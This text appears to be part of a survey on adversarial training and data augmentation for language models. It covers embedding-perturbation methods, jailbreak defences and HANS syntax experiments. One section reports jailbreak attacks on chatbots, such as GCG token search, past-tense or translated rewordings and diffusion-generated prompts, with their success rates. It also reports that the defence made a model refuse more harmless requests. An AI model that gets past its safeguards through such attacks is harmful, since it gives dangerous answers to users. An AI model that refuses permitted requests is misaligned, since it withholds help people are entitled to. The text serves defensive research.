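Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Dividing gₜ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the step length. If the updated δ is longer than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to length ε.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the gradient stays at (3, 4), α is 0.1 and ε is 0.15. If δ starts at zero, the first step moves it to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. The second step would move it to (0.12, 0.16), but that has length 0.2, which exceeds ε, so the projection shrinks it to (0.09, 0.12). K such steps require K forward and backward passes per training update, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning.

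### What FreeLB, SMART and ALUM change

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, get more out of those passes. The backward pass that computes the gradient for δ also yields the gradient for θ at almost no extra cost, and standard adversarial training throws most of these away. FreeLB averages them over all K steps and then updates θ once:

update direction = (1/K) Σₜ ∇_θ L(f_θ(X + δₜ), y)

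This is like training on K versions of every example. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updated θ after every step, so each new δ was computed for parameters that had already changed.

Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, not security. It raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. They tested robustness only in embedding space and did not run a word attack. On examples that every model classified correctly, they took 2,000 gradient steps to find the perturbation that raised the loss most. With FreeLB, RoBERTa's median increase in loss fell from 0.0102 to 0.0036 on a paraphrase task and from 0.00061 to 0.00014 on a grammar task. Standard projected gradient training also helped on the paraphrase task (0.0057), but it made the increase about twenty times larger on the grammar task.

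Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss on the unperturbed text and add a consistency loss:

L(θ) + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of [ KL(f(x̃ᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ)) + KL(f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x̃ᵢ)) ]

This is the KL term from RIFT's loss, taken in both directions to make it symmetric. If a model gives an ambiguous pair labeled "entailment" a 60% chance of entailment, FreeLB trains it towards 100% at every perturbed point. SMART's penalty ignores the label and is zero as long as the prediction stays at 60%. A second penalty in SMART stops each update from moving the model's predictions far from its recent ones.

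RoBERTa scored 53.7% on Adversarial NLI after training on the benchmark's own training set, SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset. Adding SMART raised the score to 57.1%. Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 points on the development set and 7.4 on the test set, but their table lists the 53.7% as a test score, which would make the test gain 3.4 points too. Either way, the perturbations matter less than the data, since RoBERTa had scored 31.1% without any training examples from the benchmark. SMART also raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI's mismatched genres from 84.4% to 86.0%, slightly more than on the matched ones (84.5% to 85.6%).

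*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which applies the same kind of penalty during pre-training. Several words often fit a blank in the pre-training text, and a penalty for changed predictions doesn't require the model to predict the original one. Liu and colleagues found that this penalty worked better than the label-based objective. They pre-trained BERT for a million steps and used the penalty in the second half. Each step with the penalty needs two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass, so they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. All three models in the table then had ordinary fine-tuning.

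| Pre-training of BERT | MNLI, mismatched (accuracy) | Adversarial NLI (accuracy) | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | HellaSwag (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 84.4 | 47.4 | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 84.8 | 47.8 | 56.2 | 40.3 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 86.1 | 50.1 | 60.4 | 44.0 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. SQuAD tests whether it can answer questions about a passage, and the adversarial version adds a distracting sentence to the passage. ALUM's gain on adversarial SQuAD may just reflect a better model overall, since it removes about a tenth of the remaining error on both versions. On ordinary SQuAD, it raises F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) to 90.8, from 89.6 for the longer-trained BERT. The adversarial gain would otherwise be surprising, because Tamber and colleagues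 found that training on word swaps did not help a reranker against inserted sentences.

ALUM also helped on biomedical papers, which are far from the Wikipedia text used for pre-training. F1 rose by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three tasks of finding the names of genes, diseases and the like, but these tests did not include a comparison at equal training time.

### A perturbed embedding may not be a sentence

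BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding that is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Almost all points in that space correspond to no word. SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001, so a BERT embedding can move by at most 0.0003, a tiny fraction of the distance to the nearest synonym. A model could give the same answer throughout this small region around every training text and still change its answer when someone replaces "film" with "movie".

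The FreeLB paper describes its adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no text edit can. This is true only if ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation, is large enough to reach the embeddings of the words an attacker would use.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested this with BERT-Attack in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, using 300 reviews each for Yelp and IMDb and 1,000 examples for the other tasks.

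| Accuracy under BERT-Attack (%) | BERT | FreeLB | SMART | BERT with virtual augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 48.7 | 40.0 | 43.7 | 53.3 |
| IMDb | 31.0 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 30.7 |
| AG News | 32.7 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 45.0 |
| MR | 21.0 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 33.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 16.3 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 34.2 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 41.0 |

FreeLB and SMART each do worse than plain BERT on four of the six tasks. Most of the gaps are small, but the drops of 17 and 20 points on IMDb are far too large to be due to chance. SMART was run without its second penalty, which needed too much memory. Zhou and colleagues think gradient-based perturbations don't cover these attacks, which make discrete changes.

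Their own method, virtual data augmentation, keeps perturbations close to real words. A masked language model reads the sentence and gives every word i in its vocabulary a probability pᵢ of standing at a given position. The method adds Gaussian noise, turns the results into weights and takes the weighted average of the word embeddings eᵢ:

p′ᵢ = softmax(pᵢ + noise) and ê = Σᵢ p′ᵢ · eᵢ

The new embedding for "good" might be mostly "good" with some "great" and a little "nice". The noise changes the blend each time. (The softmax presumably acts on the model's raw scores, because applying it to probabilities, which all lie between 0 and 1, would give every word in the vocabulary nearly the same weight.) Training then applies SMART's symmetric penalty to any difference between the predictions for the original and the blended embeddings.

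As the last column shows, this helped on every task except IMDb, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed the same or rose slightly. Blending seems to matter most for pairs of sentences. On one such task, picking a single replacement word by its probability gave 14.9% accuracy under attack, below plain BERT's 16.3%, while blending gave 20.6%. The two methods did about equally well on AG News. The drop on sentence pairs fits Yoo and Qi's finding that such replacements hurt on NLI.

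Virtual augmentation also combines well with ordinary attack examples. On MR's development set, BERT scored 21.5% under attack with neither method, 28.7% after training on attack examples, 32.6% with virtual augmentation, and 38.6% with both.

### Larger perturbations and friendlier examples

If small perturbations fail because they never reach another word, larger ones should work better. FreeLB++ removes the size limit ε and takes more gradient steps. *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu et al., 2022) compares it with FreeLB and with attack examples added as text. The paper limits TextFooler to changing 15% of the words on SST-2 and 10% on IMDb.

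| Training of BERT (accuracy, %) | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, attacked | IMDb, unaltered | IMDb, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 32.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| Attack examples as text | 92.2 | 46.7 | 91.4 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB | 93.1 | 42.7 | 91.3 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
| Friendly examples, one gradient step | 92.8 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| Friendly examples, FreeLB++ with 30 steps | 92.7 | 52.5 | 92.4 | 59.0 |

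On IMDb, removing the limit on perturbation size and taking 30 steps raises FreeLB's accuracy under attack by 15 points, which supports the idea that the original perturbations were too small. On SST-2 the same change adds only three points, and increasing the steps to 50 lowers accuracy on unaltered text to 92.0% without improving robustness. Training on attack examples as text beats FreeLB on SST-2 and matches it on IMDb, where FreeLB++ does much better than both.

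FreeLB helps here, although it hurt in the BERT-Attack tests. The source of the replacement words can't fully explain the difference, because FreeLB also gained slightly on IMDb (36.0% to 37.6%) against BAE, which also uses a masked language model. Differences in training settings or attack limits may explain the rest. Any claim that FreeLB protects against word substitution should therefore include the set-up.

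The friendly examples in the last two rows come from an experiment by Zhu, Gu and colleagues. They first trained a model only on successful attack examples from SST-2, with their original labels. The model fitted these examples almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of ordinary test sentences correctly. They then undid the last word change in each example, so that the attacked model classified it correctly again, and trained on the revised examples. Test accuracy returned to about 93%.

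On a task with two classes, 15% is much worse than guessing, so the first model had learned nearly the reverse of the right rule. The attack had altered every negative text until the original model classified it as positive, but the training set still labeled it negative, so the usual signs of a positive review came with the wrong label. Mixing attack examples with the original data avoids this problem (92.2% in the table).

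A friendly example lies just short of the decision boundary, the line where the model's prediction changes, so it takes fewer gradient steps to reach hard cases from there. On IMDb, one step from friendly examples beats 30 steps of FreeLB++ from the original texts. The gains from changing words and perturbing embeddings also roughly add up. Against TextBugger, which alters both characters and words, BERT scored 38.5% on SST-2, 44.4% with friendly examples, 47.4% with FreeLB++ and 53.8% with both. One weakness is that the friendly examples are made once, before training, while the decision boundary moves as the model trains.

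### Smoothness as a regulariser

Training on perturbed embeddings could still be worthwhile even if they correspond to no sentence. A model that reacts strongly to tiny changes has probably fitted accidental patterns in its training set, and penalising this sensitivity can improve accuracy on new text even when no one attacks the model. FreeLB's GLUE gain and ALUM's results on biomedical text are consistent with this. In vision, however, adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues suggest that embedding perturbations may stay closer to realistic inputs, but leave the theory to later work.

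SMART's gains come partly from perturbing embeddings and partly from a second penalty, which limits how far each update moves the model's predictions. On RTE, an NLI dataset with about 2,500 training pairs, SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and the second penalty alone raised it to 70.8%. The perturbation penalty mattered more on the much larger MNLI, where accuracy was 85.4% with that penalty alone and 84.8% with the second penalty alone.

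*ROAST* (Kim, Mao and colleagues, 2023) measured several kinds of robustness. Its method takes a single gradient step in embedding space and trains on both the original and the perturbed text, with a consistency loss. To limit the forgetting that Dong and colleagues described, it mostly updates the parameters that matter most for the task, judged by gradient size. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and tested it on five other sentiment datasets, then did the same with MNLI and seven other entailment datasets. Their adversarial tests include saved TextFooler examples, AdvGLUE and examples that people wrote to fool models. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The anomaly score measures how well that confidence separates task texts from unrelated ones, and a perfect score is 100.

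| Training of RoBERTa | Same source (%) | Shifted sources (%) | Adversarial (%) | Calibration error | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 96.3 | 91.8 | 66.3 | 7.1 | 86.7 |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 96.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 6.5 | 89.8 |
| SST-2, SMART | 96.9 | 91.5 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 90.9 |
| SST-2, ROAST | 96.9 | 92.4 | 72.6 | 5.5 | 90.4 |
| MNLI, ordinary | 90.0 | 64.3 | 48.6 | 12.6 | 92.1 |
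| MNLI, FreeLB | 90.3 | 64.9 | 49.5 | 12.3 | 93.2 |
| MNLI, SMART | 90.7 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 11.4 | 91.4 |
| MNLI, ROAST | 90.6 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 11.0 | 93.3 |

Adversarial accuracy rises by one to six points in every case, although fixed sets of saved examples tend to overstate how well a defence works. Accuracy on shifted sources hardly changes, and it falls slightly for SMART on both tasks and for ROAST on MNLI. Calibration improves in every case.

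Kim and colleagues report that, averaged across their measures on SST-2, ROAST closed 18.4% of the gap to a perfect score. More than half of that improvement comes from calibration and anomaly detection. Training only the model's top layer first and then the whole network, with no perturbation, came close to ROAST. It reached 72.5% adversarial accuracy on SST-2 and an even lower calibration error of 4.1, but gained almost nothing on MNLI's adversarial tests.

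### What carries over to generative models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but attackers look for prompts that get an answer anyway. Searching for such prompts token by token during training takes a lot of compute, so recent defences use continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request instead. Each training step finds a perturbation that makes the harmful answer more likely, then updates the model to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Another loss term, computed on harmless conversations, keeps the model useful.

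When a chatbot is trained to refuse to give harmful answers, changing the input rarely makes the old label wrong. The chatbot should withhold a harmful answer whatever the input, so even a perturbed embedding that matches no sentence has a correct response.

Fu and Wang (2026) tested the method on six chatbots with two to eight billion parameters in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. Success rates for GCG, an attack that searches for tokens to add to a request, fell from 11–85% to 3–24%. This shows that training in embedding space can protect against changes to the tokens themselves.

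They also offer a theory of why. They study a simplified transformer that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker shifts M of the examples by up to ρ each. For a model trained with embedding perturbations of size ε, they prove that

expected error under attack ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is σ_min. A larger ε lowers the first term, so perturbing embeddings gives a better guarantee against changes to the inputs. But the inputs in this theory are vectors of real numbers that an attacker can shift slightly, so the theory doesn't explain how smoothness carries over to replacing one word with another.

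Continuous adversarial training can make chatbots much less useful. Fu and Wang had a language model compare each chatbot's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older reference model. After the training, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16% and Vicuna-7B's from 77% to 37%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 91% to 77%. Adding a term to even out the singular values, as the theory suggests, raised Vicuna's win rate to 65% and Mistral's to 29%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 30%. That version also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight. This change alone could explain the improvements, especially since changing the strength of the new term made little consistent difference.

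Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that better perturbations leave a larger problem untouched. Write ℓ(x, y; θ) for the loss at the worst perturbation of one example. Training minimises its average over a fixed dataset D, but safety depends on its average over the whole distribution q of requests that people might make:

R_emp(θ) = E over D of ℓ(x, y; θ) and R_pop(θ) = E over q of ℓ(x, y; θ)

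A stronger inner search improves ℓ around each training prompt, but it can't supply prompts that the dataset lacks. For example, some models refuse a harmful request but answer it when someone rephrases it in the past tense or translates it into another language. The reworded requests are ordinary sentences, but they are far from anything in the training set.

Hu and colleagues fill the gap with a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts that might have led to a given answer. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in a training set and apply continuous adversarial training to the 16 most effective. As in FreeLB++, they set no limit on the size of the perturbation and control it through the number of steps.

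| Attack success on Llama-3-8B (%) | GCG | Many random variations | Prompts from the diffusion model | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| New prompts without perturbation | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| New prompts with perturbation | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Perturbation alone stops the token-level attacks but not the natural-sounding prompts, and training on new prompts alone does nearly the opposite. But the diffusion attack uses the same technique that produced the new training prompts, so the fall from 88% to 32% probably overstates the protection against rewordings from other sources. Both versions with perturbation also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It complied with 66% of them before training and 46% afterwards, though its general knowledge scores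 hardly changed.

The quality of the new prompts mattered as well as their number. In a separate test, training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues instead used the 16 least effective prompts of each thousand, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt per behaviour.

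## Can a few hundred sentences with altered syntax make a model attend to word order?

Perturbing embeddings trains a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. Correcting BERT's failure on HANS requires nearly the opposite, because the model has to distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer."

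*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, pre-training did not give BERT the syntactic knowledge it needs. Fine-tuning would then have to teach it how each construction affects inference, which would take many examples, and learning one construction would help little with others. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already extracts the syntax but does not use it for inference, because so few MNLI pairs depend on it. In that case, a small number of examples of one construction should improve performance on others as well. Each hypothesis could be true for different parts of grammar.

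### Turning one MNLI pair into new examples

Min and colleagues used the parse trees that come with MNLI to find sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. They excluded telephone conversations, pronoun subjects and objects, and the verbs "be" and "have". They then applied inversion, which swaps the subject and object and usually changes the meaning, and passivisation, which makes the sentence passive but keeps its meaning.

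One MNLI pair has the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", with the label "entailment". Inverting the hypothesis h gives INV(h), "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Min and colleagues paired the new sentence in two ways:

- **Original premise:** (p, h) becomes (p, INV(h)). "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".
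- **Transformed hypothesis:** (p, h) becomes (h, INV(h)). "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

With the transformed hypothesis, the two sentences differ only in word order and the verb's ending. The original premise doesn't contain the verb "contain", so a model given that premise could reject the entailment without using word order.

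Passivisation can produce examples with either label. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" entails its passive, "16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection". Swapping the subject and object before passivising gives "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which the original sentence does not entail.

Nobody checked the output by hand. One inverted sentence reads "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels are also wrong. If the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too, but the method labels that pair as non-entailment.

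The sets contained 101, 405 or 1,215 examples, and the largest made MNLI only 0.3% larger. Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds for each kind and size of set, and with 15 seeds for inversion with a transformed hypothesis, which worked best. They compared these runs with 100 runs on MNLI alone. They drew each set only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of sentences. As a control, they shuffled the words of both sentences in a pair and gave the pair a random label.

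### What BERT learned from the inverted sentences

The table gives accuracy on HANS pairs that have full word overlap but are not entailments. BERT trained on MNLI alone averaged 28%.

| Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs (%) | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | 41 | 43 | 31 |
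| Inversion and passivisation mixed, transformed hypothesis | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Shuffled words, random label | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, the rule "overlap means entailment" is right on 89% of the MNLI pairs that clearly support or contradict it. Adding 405 inverted pairs lowers that to about 76%, and adding 1,215 lowers it to 59%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came while the rule was still right about three-quarters of the time.

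Every added pair in the most successful set was an inversion, so results on other constructions are a better test of the two hypotheses.

| Accuracy on HANS (%), MNLI alone → with 1,215 inversions | Not entailed | Entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 → 100 | – |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 |
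| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 |
| Hypothesis is a complete clause from the premise | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 |

After training on inversions, BERT usually stopped predicting that "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" entails "The doctors saw the manager". It also did much better on pairs like "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where the first sentence does not entail the second. This transfer supports the missed connection hypothesis, since a few hundred examples could hardly have taught BERT the grammar of relative clauses from scratch.

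Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but accuracy on entailed ones fell from 96% to 77%. The average of the two therefore rose by only 13 points, from 62% to 75%. The medium-sized mixed set did slightly better by this measure, with 64% on non-entailed pairs and 92% on entailed ones. It also had the highest overall HANS score of Min and colleagues' sets, 65% compared with 57% for MNLI alone. This is probably because it includes overlapping pairs with both labels, whereas every inverted pair is a non-entailment.

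Some of the improvement may come from a shift in BERT's decision boundary between the labels. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that a low score on such test sets often reflects a mismatch between the classifier's decision boundary and the model's internal representations, rather than missing knowledge. A shifted boundary would explain why BERT now also rejects more true entailments. This explanation would still fit the missed connection hypothesis, because moving the boundary helps only if the model already represents the two kinds of sentence differently.

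The augmentation fails most clearly on passives. Min and colleagues think pre-training may not have given BERT a usable representation of them, in line with the inadequacy hypothesis, and that it would need many more examples. Another possible explanation is that BERT learned to reject any hypothesis that reverses the order of the nouns. This would fit the scores after the augmentation, when BERT predicted entailment for 87% of the non-entailed passives but only 67% of the entailed ones. The rule works for every inverted training pair, but it wrongly rejects the step from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", and it doesn't stop BERT from wrongly accepting "The authors supported the tourists".

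But BERT must have learned more than this rule, because its accuracy also rose from 45% to 81% on pairs where the nouns stay in the same order. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists".

Training on passives did not fix the problem either. With 1,215 passivised pairs added to its training data, BERT got 1% of HANS's non-entailed passives right, fewer than with inversions. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT learns to check word order only when it sees a marker of the passive, such as the word "by".

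### How much can change with the random seed?

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the 100 baselines from the same pre-trained BERT on the same MNLI examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On non-entailed overlap pairs, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, some runs scored 0% and one scored 66%. Apparently, many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and small random differences in training determine which one a run finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models,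 which found that the models using syntax and the models relying on overlap lay in separate basins (low-loss regions) of the parameter space.

This makes comparisons between single runs nearly worthless on HANS. If each score has a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17. A single run with a useless augmentation and a single run without it would differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time. When the average of 15 runs is compared with the average of 100, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about three points, so Min and colleagues' 45-point rise is reliable. Their five-seed results are less reliable, and the seven-point gain from 1,215 shuffled pairs could easily be noise.

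Results from other remedies vary as much across seeds. *UNMASK* describes a 2026 method that searches for shortcuts and then trains BERT to rely on them less. The method raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a spread of 19 points over three seeds. MNLI accuracy fell by about one point.

### Training on the challenge set's own templates

In the original HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, generated from the same 30 templates as HANS. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

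BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues trained it five more times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those.

| Accuracy on a left-out template (%) | MNLI alone | With the other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped, not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases, not entailed | 25 | 97 |
| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", not entailed | 22 | 98 |
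| "The president remembered that the actors performed", entailed | 99 | 43 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", entailed | 100 | 3 |
| Passives, not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| Passives, entailed | 100 | 0 |

When each of the 15 non-entailed templates was left out of training in turn, average accuracy on the omitted template rose from 12% to 56%. For the 15 entailed templates, it fell from 98% to 73%. So BERT learned something general from the added pairs, but part of what it learned was to predict entailment less often when the sentences share words, as in Min and colleagues' experiment.

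Adding passive examples failed with either label, apparently because BERT learned to associate passive premises with whichever label they carried in training. Anyone who adds examples of a construction should therefore include both labels, or the construction becomes a shortcut.

The improvement also depended on sentence length. McCoy and colleagues tested the augmented BERT on a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, with the two sides swapped. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences (coincidentally the same figures as Min and colleagues' main result), but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues think this is because most HANS sentences are short. Min and colleagues took their examples from real MNLI sentences partly to avoid this kind of dependence on superficial features.

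### Is the gap in the data or in the model?

The HANS-like pairs helped the decomposable attention model much less. This older network ignores word order by design. It got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. ESIM, which reads words in sequence but has no pre-training, reached 100% on the same pairs. Both had scored about 1% before the augmentation, so no one could tell from those scores alone which model could learn the task.

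Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of contrast into a general test. They take a model trained on the original dataset and continue training it on a small number of challenge examples, often about 100. Training stops once accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five epochs. They then test the model on both datasets:

- If it does well on both, the original training data lacked variety.
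- If neither score changes, the model itself probably can't handle the challenge.
- If accuracy on the original data drops, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because they have different proportions of each label.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) tests this on ESIM and the decomposable attention model by fine-tuning them on small numbers of altered MNLI pairs. One set reduces word overlap by adding "and true is true" to each hypothesis. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the original and altered pairs, and it kept its accuracy on MNLI. Neither model improved much on misspelled words, and a version of ESIM that also reads individual characters did no better.

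A closed gap can be misleading, as a set of arithmetic problems shows. ESIM closed the gap completely with 100 examples, though it lost a good deal of accuracy on MNLI. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those were labelled "neutral". Three simple rules based on such patterns correctly labelled more than 80% of the set.

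The same doubt applies to "and true is true", since a model only has to learn to ignore that phrase. Inoculation can show that a model can fit a challenge set, but not that it has learned the skill the set was meant to test. Min and colleagues' design is stronger because the added examples came from MNLI and the test covered constructions the transformation had not produced.

The method also needs a reasonable balance of labels. If all the challenge examples share one label, further training on them just teaches the model to predict that label everywhere. Min and colleagues used inverted pairs that all share one label, but mixed them into MNLI, which has many examples with the other labels.

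Later work with a stronger model found the same conflict between old and new data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) took RoBERTa models that judge statements about tables and fine-tuned each on 100 to 300 altered examples. Accuracy improved on the altered tables but fell on the original test sets.

### Paraphrases, pruned trees and exchanged phrases

Other methods use parse trees to make training sentences more varied. A syntactically controlled paraphrase network rewrites a sentence to fit a target structure. It might turn "The judge left because the actor was late" into "Because the actor was late, the judge left". Like other harmless reorderings, these paraphrases keep their original labels, so they can't teach a model that word order matters. Min and colleagues cite the 2018 paper that introduced these networks as one of several studies in which augmentation helped with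 the kind of example it added but not with others.

Cropping and rotation work on a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Cropping removes branches, so "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" becomes "The judge saw the doctors". Rotation moves branches around the main verb. In languages that mark subjects and objects with word endings, a rotated sentence can keep its meaning. In English, rotation may produce "The doctors saw the judge", which is Min and colleagues' inversion and needs a new label. Cropping has a different drawback for inference, because using the cropped sentence as a hypothesis for the full one usually creates an entailment pair with complete word overlap, which strengthens the rule that HANS tests.

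Zhang, Yang and Yang (2022), in *TreeMix*, exchange phrases between training examples. They parse two sentences, pick a phrase from each and put the second phrase in place of the first. The label of the new sentence is a blend of the two old ones, weighted by the number of words from each:

ŷ = (words kept · yᵢ + words inserted · yⱼ) / (words kept + words inserted)

Suppose TreeMix takes the negative sentence "They will find little interest in this poor film" and replaces "this poor film" with "a touching love story" from a positive review. The result, "They will find little interest in a touching love story", has six words from the negative sentence and four from the positive review, so its label is 60% negative and 40% positive. A reader would probably call it plainly negative. TreeMix uses syntax to choose which words to move, but the label depends only on how many words came from each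 side. Training on that label therefore does little to directly teach the model how "little interest" affects the rest of the sentence.

TreeMix helps somewhat on ordinary test data. Averaged over five seeds, it raised BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9% on SST-2 and from 68.2% to 70.6% on RTE, but only from 84.3% to 84.5% on the much larger MNLI. Exchanging random stretches of text instead of phrases lowered SST-2 accuracy by 0.8 points, so most of the gain there came from respecting phrase boundaries. Random stretches worked better on IMDb's long reviews.

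These tests all use data from the training source. The strongest evidence that TreeMix helps with new combinations comes from SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into sequences of actions. In one version, "jump" appears only on its own in training, and the test set contains commands such as "jump twice". TreeMix raised accuracy from 0% to 72%. An earlier method that swaps fragments found in similar contexts reached 87%, and the two together reached 99%. On another version, TreeMix stayed at 0% because the parser never isolates "around" as a phrase that TreeMix could exchange. The classification experiments did not include HANS, so they don't show whether exchanging phrases reduces reliance on word overlap.

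### Do newer models still fall for word overlap?

Larger models show the same pattern in a milder form. In another set-up in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, the Llama and Qwen models both scored above 91% on MNLI, well ahead of BERT. On HANS, they got about 99% of the entailed pairs right but only 42% and 43% of the non-entailed ones.

The balance of the training data still matters at this size. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MNLI and then on pairs that another copy of the model had generated. They expected the generated pairs to strengthen the overlap rule, but found no consistent effect. In the generated data, 92% of fully overlapping pairs were entailments, only slightly more than the 90% in MNLI. When they selected pairs so that every entailment had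 full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero.

Models that answer from a prompt don't train directly on MNLI's label statistics, but small ones still do badly on HANS. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Given four solved examples in the prompt, it never rose above chance on HANS. Among fully trained Llama 3.1 models, the largest, with 405 billion parameters, did best. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without any examples, compared with 52% for a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 probably do better.

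Min, Yang and Wein also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o more likely to reject an entailment, which helps on HANS for much the same reason that inverted sentences helped BERT.

Newer models also seem to underuse the syntactic information they have. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four language models and found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reliably track who did what to whom. But that information shapes the models' overall representation of a sentence less than it shapes people's.

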